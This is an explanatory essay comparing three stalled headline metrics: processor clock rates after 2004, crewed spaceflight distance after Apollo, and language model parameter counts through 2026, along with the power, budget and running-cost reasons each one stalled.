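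The forecasters were wrong about voltage. The roadmap projected that the supply voltage for fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016, while the threshold voltage would fall from 190 millivolts to 3. Leakage per unit of transistor width would rise a thousandfold. The roadmap was partly a list of targets for suppliers, and it marked many of the requirements as having no known solution. The forecasters had some reason for optimism, since CMOS had resolved an earlier power crisis and a new insulator was about to solve another problem. Even after the October 2004 cancellation, The Register (2004) expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006.

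### A physical or an economic limit?

There is a good case for calling the limit physical, because the 60 millivolts come from the random thermal motion of electrons. No amount of spending can lower that figure for a conventional transistor at room temperature. This limit therefore ended the period in which each generation of chips could run faster without producing more heat.

But 3.8 GHz was not a physical limit on clock rates. The chip that Intel cancelled would have been only 5% faster, and desktop chips have since run well above that speed. By 2001 Intel had built individual transistors that switched more than a trillion times a second, although each processor cycle has to be long enough for a signal to cross a chain of gates. Engineers also knew how to remove more heat. Dennard, Cai and Kumar suggested pumping liquid through tiny grooves in the back of the chip.

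Raising clock rates further would have increased power use much more than speed. Running an existing chip faster usually requires a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to clock rate, power grows with the cube of the clock rate, by the formula P = aCV²f. Doubling the clock rate then takes eight times the power, as does doubling the speed of a propeller aircraft. A 100-watt desktop chip would need 800 watts and a cooling system that could remove that much heat, and programs would run at most twice as fast.

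Even the lowest practical voltage is partly a matter of choice. Horowitz and colleagues cite Nose and Sakurai's finding that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching. Designers therefore let leakage grow until a lower threshold voltage would waste more energy than it saved. For a simple gate running at 1 volt, Horowitz and colleagues put the best threshold at 182 millivolts. Intel also had to choose what its engineers worked on, and The Register reported that it thought they would be more useful working on dual-core chips than on a slightly faster Pentium.

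Both descriptions are correct. The physical limit explains why clock rates suddenly became harder to raise after 30 years of easy gains, and the economic limit explains why they stopped at a few gigahertz even though processors cooled with liquid helium can reach nine. Cheaper cooling could raise clock rates somewhat, but a return to the old growth would probably need a switch that works on a different principle, much as faster aircraft needed the jet engine. Researchers have built transistors that beat the 60-millivolt limit, but none has replaced the conventional kind in commercial processors.

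### More work per cycle and more cores

A processor's speed depends on its clock rate and on how much it does in each cycle. Hennessy (2019), a computer scientist at Stanford, broke down the roughly millionfold growth in performance over about 40 years. Clock rates rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300. Handling longer numbers contributed a factor of about 4, carrying out several instructions at once a factor of 10 to 20, and going from one core to 32 a factor of 32. Together, these last three changes multiplied performance by between 1,300 and 2,600, at least as much as the clock did.

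Getting more work out of each cycle has diminishing returns. Kahng cites a rule of thumb that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the old one but is only 50% faster. Two copies of the old design fit into the same space and can do twice the work, if there is enough work for both.

Extra cores also use power more efficiently. If a designer lowers both the voltage and the clock rate of a core by 20%, its power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and together do up to 60% more work. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that two further generations of smaller transistors would allow four times as many cores on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. This required a modest cut in voltage, which depended on making transistors more uniform.

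The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the main limit on the speed of a single processor and that the industry had turned to chips containing several lower-power processors. AMD's latest server chips, launched in July 2026, have up to 256 cores and clock rates of just over 5 GHz (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). If all 256 cores ran at 5 GHz, together they would complete 1,280 billion cycles a second, almost exactly the rate a single core would have reached if the trend of 1979 to 2004 had continued. This comparison favors the new chips, because a large server chip costs far more than a Pentium 4 did and may not be able to run every core at top speed at once.

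### Amdahl's law

A faster clock speeds up a whole program, but extra cores speed up only the parts that can run at the same time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a program needs 100 minutes on one core, and 95 minutes of that work can be divided among several cores. On 32 cores it takes 5 + 95/32, or about 8 minutes, which is 12.5 times as fast. On 256 cores it takes 5.4 minutes, which is 18.6 times as fast. Using eight times as many cores saves less than three minutes, and adding more can't bring the time below five minutes because the remaining work can't be divided.

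Adding cores did not fully make up for the stall in clock rates. A word processor or an old program written for one core gains little from the other 255 cores on a 256-core chip. Users with very large problems lose much less, because the work that can be divided among cores often grows with the size of the problem while the rest stays about the same.

### Graphics processors and the price of computing

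Graphics processors go much further in using many slower units instead of a few fast ones. To draw a picture, a computer repeats the same simple calculation for millions of points, and it can calculate each point without waiting for the others. Chipmakers therefore filled these processors with hundreds and later thousands of small arithmetic units running at modest clock rates. Around 2007 Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, made graphics processors much easier to program for other kinds of calculation.

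The table compares the Pentium 4 with two Nvidia graphics cards, using launch prices and the highest theoretical rate of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers.

| Product | Year | Clock rate (GHz) | Billion operations per second | Launch price | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4 (3.8 GHz) | 2004 | 3.8 | 15 | $637 | 0.02 |
| Nvidia GeForce GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.5 | 1,580 | $499 | 3.2 |
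| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 | 2025 | 2.4 | 105,000 | $1,999 | 52 |

Computing per dollar rose about 2,000-fold in 20 years by this measure. Much of the first jump comes from comparing two kinds of chip, and ordinary programs could not have used the extra computing power. Comparing the two graphics cards is fairer. Between them, computing per dollar grew about 16-fold in 14 years, doubling every three and a half years, before adjusting for inflation. The number of arithmetic units rose from 512 to 21,760, while the clock rate rose by only about 60%.

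Training a neural network suits this hardware because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that greatly outperformed its rivals, on two GTX 580 cards in five to six days. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 language model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which run at less than 2 GHz. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, more than 20 million times as many as the two GTX 580s could have done in six days.

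Each H100 can do roughly 600 times as many operations per second as a GTX 580, partly because it works with less precise numbers, and Meta used about 8,000 times as many processors. The growth in AI training therefore came more from using more chips than from making each one faster, and almost none of it came from higher clock rates.

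## Crewed spaceflight after Apollo

Crewed spaceflight's main customer lost interest, whereas computer buyers still wanted faster processors when clock rates stalled. The United States government paid for the Moon landings to beat the Soviet Union, and it began cutting the budget before the first landing. Between December 1972 and April 2026, nobody went farther than about 900 miles from Earth. The Artemis II mission then beat Apollo's distance record by 1.6%, but the speed record of 1969 still stands and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Longer journeys were physically possible, although physics makes them expensive.

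### Speed, distance and landings

The record for crewed distance from Earth rose almost entirely in one jump. Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, went about 200 miles up in 1961, and the Gemini 11 crew reached 850 miles in 1966. Two years later, Apollo 8 flew to the Moon, 234,000 miles away.

| | Apollo | Artemis II (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 24,791 mph (Apollo 10, May 1969) | 24,664 mph |
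| Greatest distance from Earth | 248,655 miles (Apollo 13, April 1970) | 252,756 miles |
| Last Moon landing | December 1972 (Apollo 17) | Flew past without landing |

A crewed spacecraft's top speed depends mainly on its destination. A capsule falling back from the Moon hits the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres per second, or just under 25,000 mph, no matter which rocket launched it. To beat the crewed speed record by much, a crew would have to return from somewhere like Mars. The speeds come from Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) and the distances from NASA (2026).

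Apollo 13 set the previous distance record partly by accident. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, and the quickest safe way home was around the far side, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II astronauts are officially farther from Earth than any human*. The Moon's distance from Earth also varies by about 25,000 miles over its orbit, six times the margin by which Artemis II beat the record. The new record therefore shows that people can reach the Moon's vicinity again, but it is little evidence that they can go farther than before.

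### What people expected in 1969

From Gagarin's flight to Apollo 13, the distance record doubled every ten and a half months on average. At that rate, astronauts would have reached Mars, about 35 million miles away at its closest, in 1976.

NASA's planners were only a little more cautious. In August 1969, just over two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA presented a plan for a crew to leave for Mars on 12 November 1981 and arrive the following August (Logsdon, 2018, *Lessons from the Past*). Its internal plans also included a 12-person space station by 1975 and a Moon base by 1976 (NASA, *55 Years Ago*).

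The plans went to the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew that President Nixon had asked for advice on what should follow Apollo. NASA's *Report of the Space Task Group, 1969* (1969) reproduces the group's conclusion that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. The group offered Nixon several budgets. The most expensive would more than double NASA's spending by 1980 and pay for a Moon base and a Mars landing in the 1980s. A cheaper option delayed the Mars landing until about 1986, and the cheapest set no date for it.

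In the early 1950s the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun forecast a large expedition to the Moon by 1977 but thought Mars might be a century away, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Apollo reached the Moon eight years before his date, and forecasters then moved the expected date for Mars about 70 years earlier.

The public was optimistic too. In 1964, after a customer in Vienna asked to book a flight to the Moon, Pan American Airways started a waiting list, which became its "First Moon Flights" Club. The airline expected flights to begin in 2000. The list had 25,000 names by the day of the first landing, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Long Before SpaceX, Pan Am Was Booking Flights to the Moon* (Humanities, 2022) reports that about 93,000 people had joined by 1971. The list grew fastest while the government was cancelling Moon missions. Membership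 was free, so the list is even weaker evidence of demand than the airlines' options on Concorde.

### Budget cuts and cancelled missions

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 1.2% in 1962 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. It then fell to 2.3% in 1969 and 1.0% in 1975. The 1969 budget year ended on 30 June, three weeks before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, so about 60% of the fall between 1966 and 1975 came before the landing.

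Some of that early fall was natural, since NASA had finished building Apollo's launch pads and designing its rockets. But the government also declined to pay for anything beyond Apollo. President Johnson, facing rising costs for the Vietnam War and domestic programmes, left the decision about what came next to his successor. In 1968, NASA stopped producing the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon. By the time of the Task Group's report, the number of people working on NASA projects, including contractors' staff, had dropped from 420,000 to about 190,000.

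Nixon rejected the group's ambitious proposals. In January 1970 he told NASA's head, Thomas Paine, that polls and conversations had convinced him the public wanted cuts in space spending. Two months later he announced that space would have to compete for money with other government programmes. Logsdon, a historian of space policy, thinks this decision had the longest-lasting effect, because most later presidents accepted it.

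NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 to free its Saturn V for Skylab, a small space station. It cancelled two more missions that September because of budget cuts. Nixon also considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17, but both flew in 1972. As the last crew left the Moon, Nixon said this might be the last time anyone walked on it in the 20th century.

In January 1972, Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle for reaching low Earth orbit and the only part of the Task Group's plan he accepted. The group had wanted it to supply a space station and support longer journeys. George Low, a senior NASA official, had suggested in 1970 that the Shuttle could keep astronauts flying without committing the country to a major new goal. That made it easy to approve, but it also meant nobody had decided where the astronauts should go. Alexander Flax, who led a panel reviewing the project for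 the White House, warned in 1971 that most of the panel doubted the programme could succeed without a long-term national commitment like Apollo's.

### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards. Each kilogram of exhaust adds a little speed, and it adds more when the rocket is light than when it is still full of propellant (fuel and oxidiser). Adding up these gains gives the rocket equation:

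Δv = v(e) × ln(m(0)/m(f))

- Δv is the total change in speed that the rocket can produce.
- v(e) is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, about 4.4 km/s for the best chemical engines in wide use.
- m(0) is the rocket's mass at the start.
- m(f) is its mass after it has burned its propellant.

The required starting mass therefore grows exponentially with Δv, doubling for every extra 3 km/s with these engines. The table is based on typical values of Δv, which for Mars apply to a spacecraft that slows down mostly in the planet's atmosphere.

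| Journey | Δv (km/s) | Starting mass per tonne at the end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to low Earth orbit | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Low Earth orbit to a path towards the Moon | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Low Earth orbit to a path towards Mars | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface and back to Earth | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Low Earth orbit to Mars's surface and back to Earth | 10.5 | 10.9 |

Reaching orbit is the hardest single step. After that, distance matters little, because a spacecraft coasts through space without using fuel, whereas an airliner burns fuel for every mile. Mars is at least 140 times as far away as the Moon, but sending a tonne towards Mars takes only about 12% more starting mass than sending it towards the Moon.

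These figures understate the launch mass that real missions need, because the final tonne includes engines and empty tanks. The table's idealised figures imply that a round trip from the ground to the Moon's surface needs only 64 tonnes at launch for each tonne that comes back. Apollo needed about 500 tonnes, since the Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes fully loaded and the capsule that returned to Earth weighed less than six.

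The duration of a Mars mission adds more to its cost than the distance does. The Task Group expected a Mars flight to last 500 to 600 days. Without recycling, a person needs about five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, so a crew of four would need 11 tonnes of supplies for 550 days, compared with 0.2 tonnes for the ten days of Artemis II. They would also need a bigger and more reliable ship, protection from radiation and a way to stay healthy without gravity. Nobody in 1969 had shown that a crew could meet all these needs, so landing on Mars in the 1980s was far from certain.

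Still, the attempt ended because of money rather than technology. The Task Group outlined a programme that would go as fast as technology allowed, but rejected it because it would need far more money than NASA was likely to get.

### One buyer with a political goal

Dozens of airlines decided separately whether to buy faster aircraft. With many independent customers, a manufacturer can start with the few who value an improvement most. Apollo had one buyer, the US government, which wanted above all to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to a landing even though polls showed that most Americans opposed the spending.

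In a race, the first landing is worth much more than later ones, so neither the American nor the Soviet government had much left to gain by going farther after Apollo 11. The Task Group wrote in 1969 that the race "has been won" for the time being, and that Soviet successes no longer frustrated the public as they once had. That December, after two landings, Nixon said he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union gave up its plans for a crewed landing after its Moon rocket had failed in all four test launches.

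This was mostly a demand limit. Clay Whitehead, an aide to Nixon, said that neither NASA nor anyone else had given the White House a compelling reason to push space. Cost also mattered, because the government might have continued if each flight had been cheap. The National Space Society recounts that the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest march to the launch site on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch. Nixon worried about seeming to take money from social programmes to pay for space.

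Logsdon leaves open whether Nixon was wrong, since Nixon may have judged the public's preferences correctly. Later attempts to revive exploration support that view. In 1990, a review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine called for NASA's budget to reach almost $40 billion by 2000, in 2000 dollars. The actual budget that year was $13.6 billion.

A single buyer can also keep a technology going after it stops making economic sense, as Britain and France did with Concorde. The argument about Apollo is therefore that progress depends on one government's priorities, which can change much faster than a market. Many airlines would have had to change their minds for spending on airliners to shift as much as NASA's budget did between 1966 and 1975.

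### Lost production lines and skills

NASA had only 15 Saturn Vs and could not quickly make more. Logsdon attributes the end of production to Nixon, while NASA dates it to 1968, before he took office. Nixon could have restarted production but chose not to, and the unused rockets became museum exhibits. The last Saturn V to fly launched Skylab in 1973.

Building a replacement took a long time, even with parts from the newer Shuttle programme. In 2010 Congress ordered NASA to develop the Space Launch System (SLS), which uses the Shuttle's main engines and longer versions of its solid-fuel boosters. It was due to fly by the end of 2016 but first flew in November 2022. On that uncrewed test, the heat shield of the Orion capsule came back "as pockmarked as the moon", according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). Apollo's heat shields had protected nine crews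 returning from the Moon. Orion's used a version of the same material but was built differently, so engineers had to work out again how it would behave.

The new rocket is also expensive. In 2022 NASA's inspector general, Paul Martin, told Congress that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, including $2.2 billion for the SLS. The SLS can put about 95 tonnes into low orbit, so launching a kilogram costs about $23,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the figure for the Saturn V at about $5,400 in 2021 dollars. The gap is large, though the two estimates may treat fixed costs differently.

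Each flight after the restart thus costs more than the flights NASA gave up, but stopping may still have saved money overall. The inspector general's office estimated that NASA would spend $93 billion on Artemis by 2025, or less than $2 billion for each year since Apollo 17. Keeping Apollo's factories and launch teams working for half a century would probably have cost more.

### Satellites, probes and space stations

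Governments and companies kept finding uses for space that didn't require sending people far away. The Task Group had already recommended more spending on communications, weather forecasting and navigation. People on Earth pay for these services or rely on them every day, and more than 10,000 working satellites now provide them.

Robotic probes took over exploring distant places. They need no food and usually no return journey, so far less mass has to be launched. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is now about 16 billion miles away, more than 60,000 times as far as any person has been. The Parker Solar Probe has reached 394,736 mph, according to IFLScience. That is 16 times the crewed record, although the probe's speed is relative to the Sun and the crewed record is relative to Earth.

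Time in space was the measure of crewed spaceflight that improved after Apollo. Apollo 17 lasted less than 13 days. The Russian cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov stayed aboard the Mir space station for 437 days in 1994 and 1995, and people have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000. Long stays provide some of the medical knowledge that a trip to Mars would require, but they do not test how a crew would cope with radiation far from Earth or manage without resupply.

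### The price of reaching orbit

NASA intended the Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap by flying often, but it flew only 135 times in 30 years. In 2018, Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, compared the cost of launching on different vehicles.

| Vehicle | Cost or list price per launch | Maximum payload to low orbit (kg) | Dollars per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle (1981–2011) | $1.5 billion | 27,500 | 54,500 |
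| Falcon 9 (2018 price) | $62 million | 22,800 | 2,720 |
| Falcon Heavy (2018 price) | $90 million | 63,800 | 1,400 |

SpaceX, a private company, makes the Falcon rockets and lands their boosters for reuse. The 20-fold difference between the Shuttle and Falcon 9 is somewhat exaggerated. The Shuttle's figure covers the cost of the whole programme, including carrying a crew, while the others are prices for cargo. The Falcon figures also combine the price of a launch with recovered boosters and the maximum payload, which the rockets can lift only if SpaceX discards the boosters. With a more realistic payload of 17,500 kilograms, a Falcon 9 launch in 2018 cost about $3,500 per kilogram, and SpaceX has since raised its list price to around $70 million.

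The lowest cost figures for the newest vehicles are targets. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that a flight of Starship, its much larger reusable rocket, might eventually cost $2 million, or $20 per kilogram with a 100-tonne load. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in October 2026 that the lunar vehicles now in development would "dramatically reduce the cost" of delivering mass to orbit and the Moon, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026).

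### What ended the stall

Artemis II set the new distance record on the SLS, one of the most expensive rockets ever built, so cheaper launch did not produce the record. Falling prices have let private customers buy shorter trips. In September 2024 Isaacman, then a businessman, commanded a privately funded flight on a Falcon 9 that reached about 870 miles, less than half a percent of the distance to the Moon but farther than anyone had gone since Apollo.

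Cheap launch is more important for landing on the Moon. SpaceX's lander, a version of Starship, has to refuel in orbit before it leaves for the Moon. Launching 1,000 tonnes of propellant would cost about $55 billion at the Shuttle's price per kilogram and $1.4 billion at Falcon Heavy's. A landing with such a vehicle would hardly be affordable at the Shuttle's prices.

The landing itself is still at least a year away. NASA (2026) announced in October that Artemis III will take four astronauts only to low Earth orbit in 2027, to test operations with the landers. Artemis IV is supposed to land in 2028. NASA will wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

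NASA's leaders now explain the hurry by pointing to China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Isaacman said in July, "We are very much in a space race right now" (IANS, *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months*, 2026). He called the implications "pretty severe" in an interview with Gohd (*'I think we will prevail'*, 2026). As the head of an agency that needs money from Congress, he has a reason to stress the rivalry, but China's lunar programme is real and the two countries' target dates are close.

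Rivalry explains the present pace better than it explains the restart. Congress ordered the SLS in 2010, when a Chinese landing was a distant prospect, and told NASA to use existing Shuttle contracts and workers where it could. Presidential announcements alone had not been enough. George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon in 1989, but Congress never funded the plan. George W. Bush proposed it again in 2004, and President Obama cancelled that plan. The SLS survived because Congress kept paying for it under successive presidents, partly to preserve jobs. Steady political support for one rocket, at a far lower level than Apollo's, therefore best explains the 2026 record.

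That support has limits. According to The Planetary Society, NASA receives 0.36% of federal spending in 2026, about a twelfth of its peak share. The White House has proposed cutting NASA's budget from $24.4 billion to $18.8 billion in 2027. Isaacman promises a permanent outpost rather than a repeat of Apollo's short visits, but the government could again lose interest once the race is over. Cheaper launches would make an outpost easier to maintain, and might eventually attract buyers other than governments.

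## Language model size: a headline metric that stalled inside AI

AI has already had a similar stall, in the size of language models. Between 2018 and 2023 the leading models grew more than ten-thousandfold, and size became the usual measure of progress. The next leading models were smaller, mainly because large ones cost too much to run. Their abilities still kept improving, and improved faster from late 2024, because developers had found ways to make models more capable without making them larger. Since 2025 the largest models have probably been growing again.

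### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. During training, a computer predicts each token in a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. More parameters let a model store more facts and capture finer patterns. Parameter count was a natural headline metric because companies published it and each larger model was plainly better than the last.

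| Model | Released | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Published |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion | Estimate |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | Published |

OpenAI never confirmed the figure for GPT-4, which comes from rumours. The other estimates come from Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, who inferred them from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated text about twice as fast as an intermediate version. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was perhaps an eighth the size of GPT-4. He warned that his figure could be off by a factor of two,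 but even at twice his estimate, or 400 billion parameters, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter the size of GPT-4.

The table gives total parameters. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token, but many newer models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the number used for each token determines how much arithmetic that token takes.

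From GPT-2 to GPT-4, parameter count doubled about every five months. If that rate had continued, the largest model would now have roughly 1,000 trillion parameters. But Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports that, according to the market research firm Omdia, the leading models grew more than 100-fold in the two years before 2021 and have grown only about 5% a year since.

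### Why growth paused

A larger model costs more to run. It performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and its parameters have to fit in the memory of a group of closely connected chips. Two of the servers that companies used in 2023 had 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory between them. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) calculates that if half of that memory held parameters, at half a byte each, there was room for about 1.3 trillion. A longer chain of servers could have held more but would have produced answers too slowly. Nesov estimates that the best use of a 2024 training budget was a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as would fit on the two servers.

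Running costs mattered less before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Erdil argues that until then, developers tried to minimise the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. Once millions of people were using the models, it made sense to spend more on training if that made each answer cheaper.

Research on training also favoured smaller models. Training takes about

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with a fixed budget C can have a larger model or more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra budget into size. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that had taken about as much computation to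 train. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, the same budget would have better suited a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

That rule minimises only the computation used in training, so a developer who expects many users should train a smaller model on more text than it recommends. Suppose a model with 35 billion parameters can match Chinchilla if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it takes about 30% more computation, but producing each token takes half as much. The smaller model uses less computation overall once it has produced about 2.4 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users would reach that point when each had received an average of 24,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 words.

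Training on more text works only while there is more good text to use. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that models of GPT-4's class had already used most of the readily available data. Nesov, however, calculates that the largest training runs will not need more data than is available until 2027, assuming developers can find up to 200 trillion unique tokens, about half of them text. After that, developers can repeat the same data, with diminishing returns.

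Cost was thus the main limit. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could have run a model with 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million output tokens. Few customers would have paid 300 times the price of GPT-4o, especially for a model that generated only 10 to 20 tokens a second.

### The disappointing models of late 2024

In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of larger models, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Many commentators concluded that this was the end of scaling, the practice of improving models by making them and their training runs bigger.

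Narayanan and colleagues thought this premature. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but the training runs might have failed for technical reasons, the models might not have improved enough on GPT-4 to release, or the developers might still have been refining them. Little new information had come out, so the sudden change of opinion mostly showed how unreliable industry insiders were. Sutskever had needed investors to believe in scaling while he was at OpenAI. By 2024 he ran a startup with far less money for computing, so he had reason to say that something else mattered more. The three argued that whether scaling continued would depend more on whether it made business sense than on whether it was technically possible.

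OpenAI released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but o1, which OpenAI had improved by a different method and released two months earlier, already did better on most hard problems.

### Reasoning, repeated attempts and distillation

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must solve the whole problem within that limit. If it first writes out its working, it can split the problem into steps, use earlier results in later ones and correct mistakes. Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct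 answers more likely.

Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, allow an unusually clean comparison. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters and start from the same base model. On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is slightly more than the best ordinary models were gaining in a year.

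Nesov suspects that OpenAI got an even larger gain from one base model by using the one behind GPT-4o for o3 and then GPT-5.1. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, further training raised the model's score by about 21 points in 18 months without adding parameters.

Developers can also use more computation on each answer after training, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times and picking the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 88% of the time. A program that reliably recognises correct answers can then raise the success rate to 88% by selecting a successful attempt whenever there is one.

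Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In the simplest version, the large model generates answers or whole texts, and the small one trains on them. This text is often cleaner and more instructive than text from the web, so the small model learns more from each token. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022, but by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. Better training data of this kind helps explain the difference.

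These methods reinforce one another. A smaller model generates text faster and more cheaply, so it can reason for longer within the same time and budget. Erdil cites this as another reason companies shrank their models. Chipmakers made a similar change when clock rates stalled, turning to many slower units working in parallel.

### What happened to capability

Epoch AI's index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Readers can therefore compare models released years apart, even when the newer ones get full marks on the older tests. The scale is arbitrary and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

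| Model | Released | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | perhaps 7 trillion (estimate) | 137.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion | 145.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 157.3 |

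The Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 3 billion parameters for each token but scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.5, which may have been 200 times its size.

At first, capability seemed to have stalled along with size. GPT-4 led for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, by only 0.3 points. The lead then began to change hands about every seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

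Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, raised the record to 174, according to Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch's trend line for that week was at about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

Reasoning probably caused much of the acceleration, but the dates do not match perfectly. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Other improvements in training may have contributed. The index is also based on test scores, which can overstate how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from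 Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Size and training computation in 2026

Model size has very likely started to grow again. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese companies, which often publish their models. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported in June that they were moving to ever larger models. 东方财富网's *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a column on a Chinese finance site, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, Qwen 3.8 Max at 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's largest model is now about 2.4 times the size of V3.

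Elon Musk has said that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that his company is also training a model with 10 trillion. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, Grok 5 was due in early 2026 but had not appeared by early December. Musk's figures imply that Grok 3 had about 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, more than the rumoured size of GPT-4.

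OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and outside estimates vary widely. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. An early version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the scoring had inflated the results of small models and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They took the gap as evidence that the method is unreliable and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

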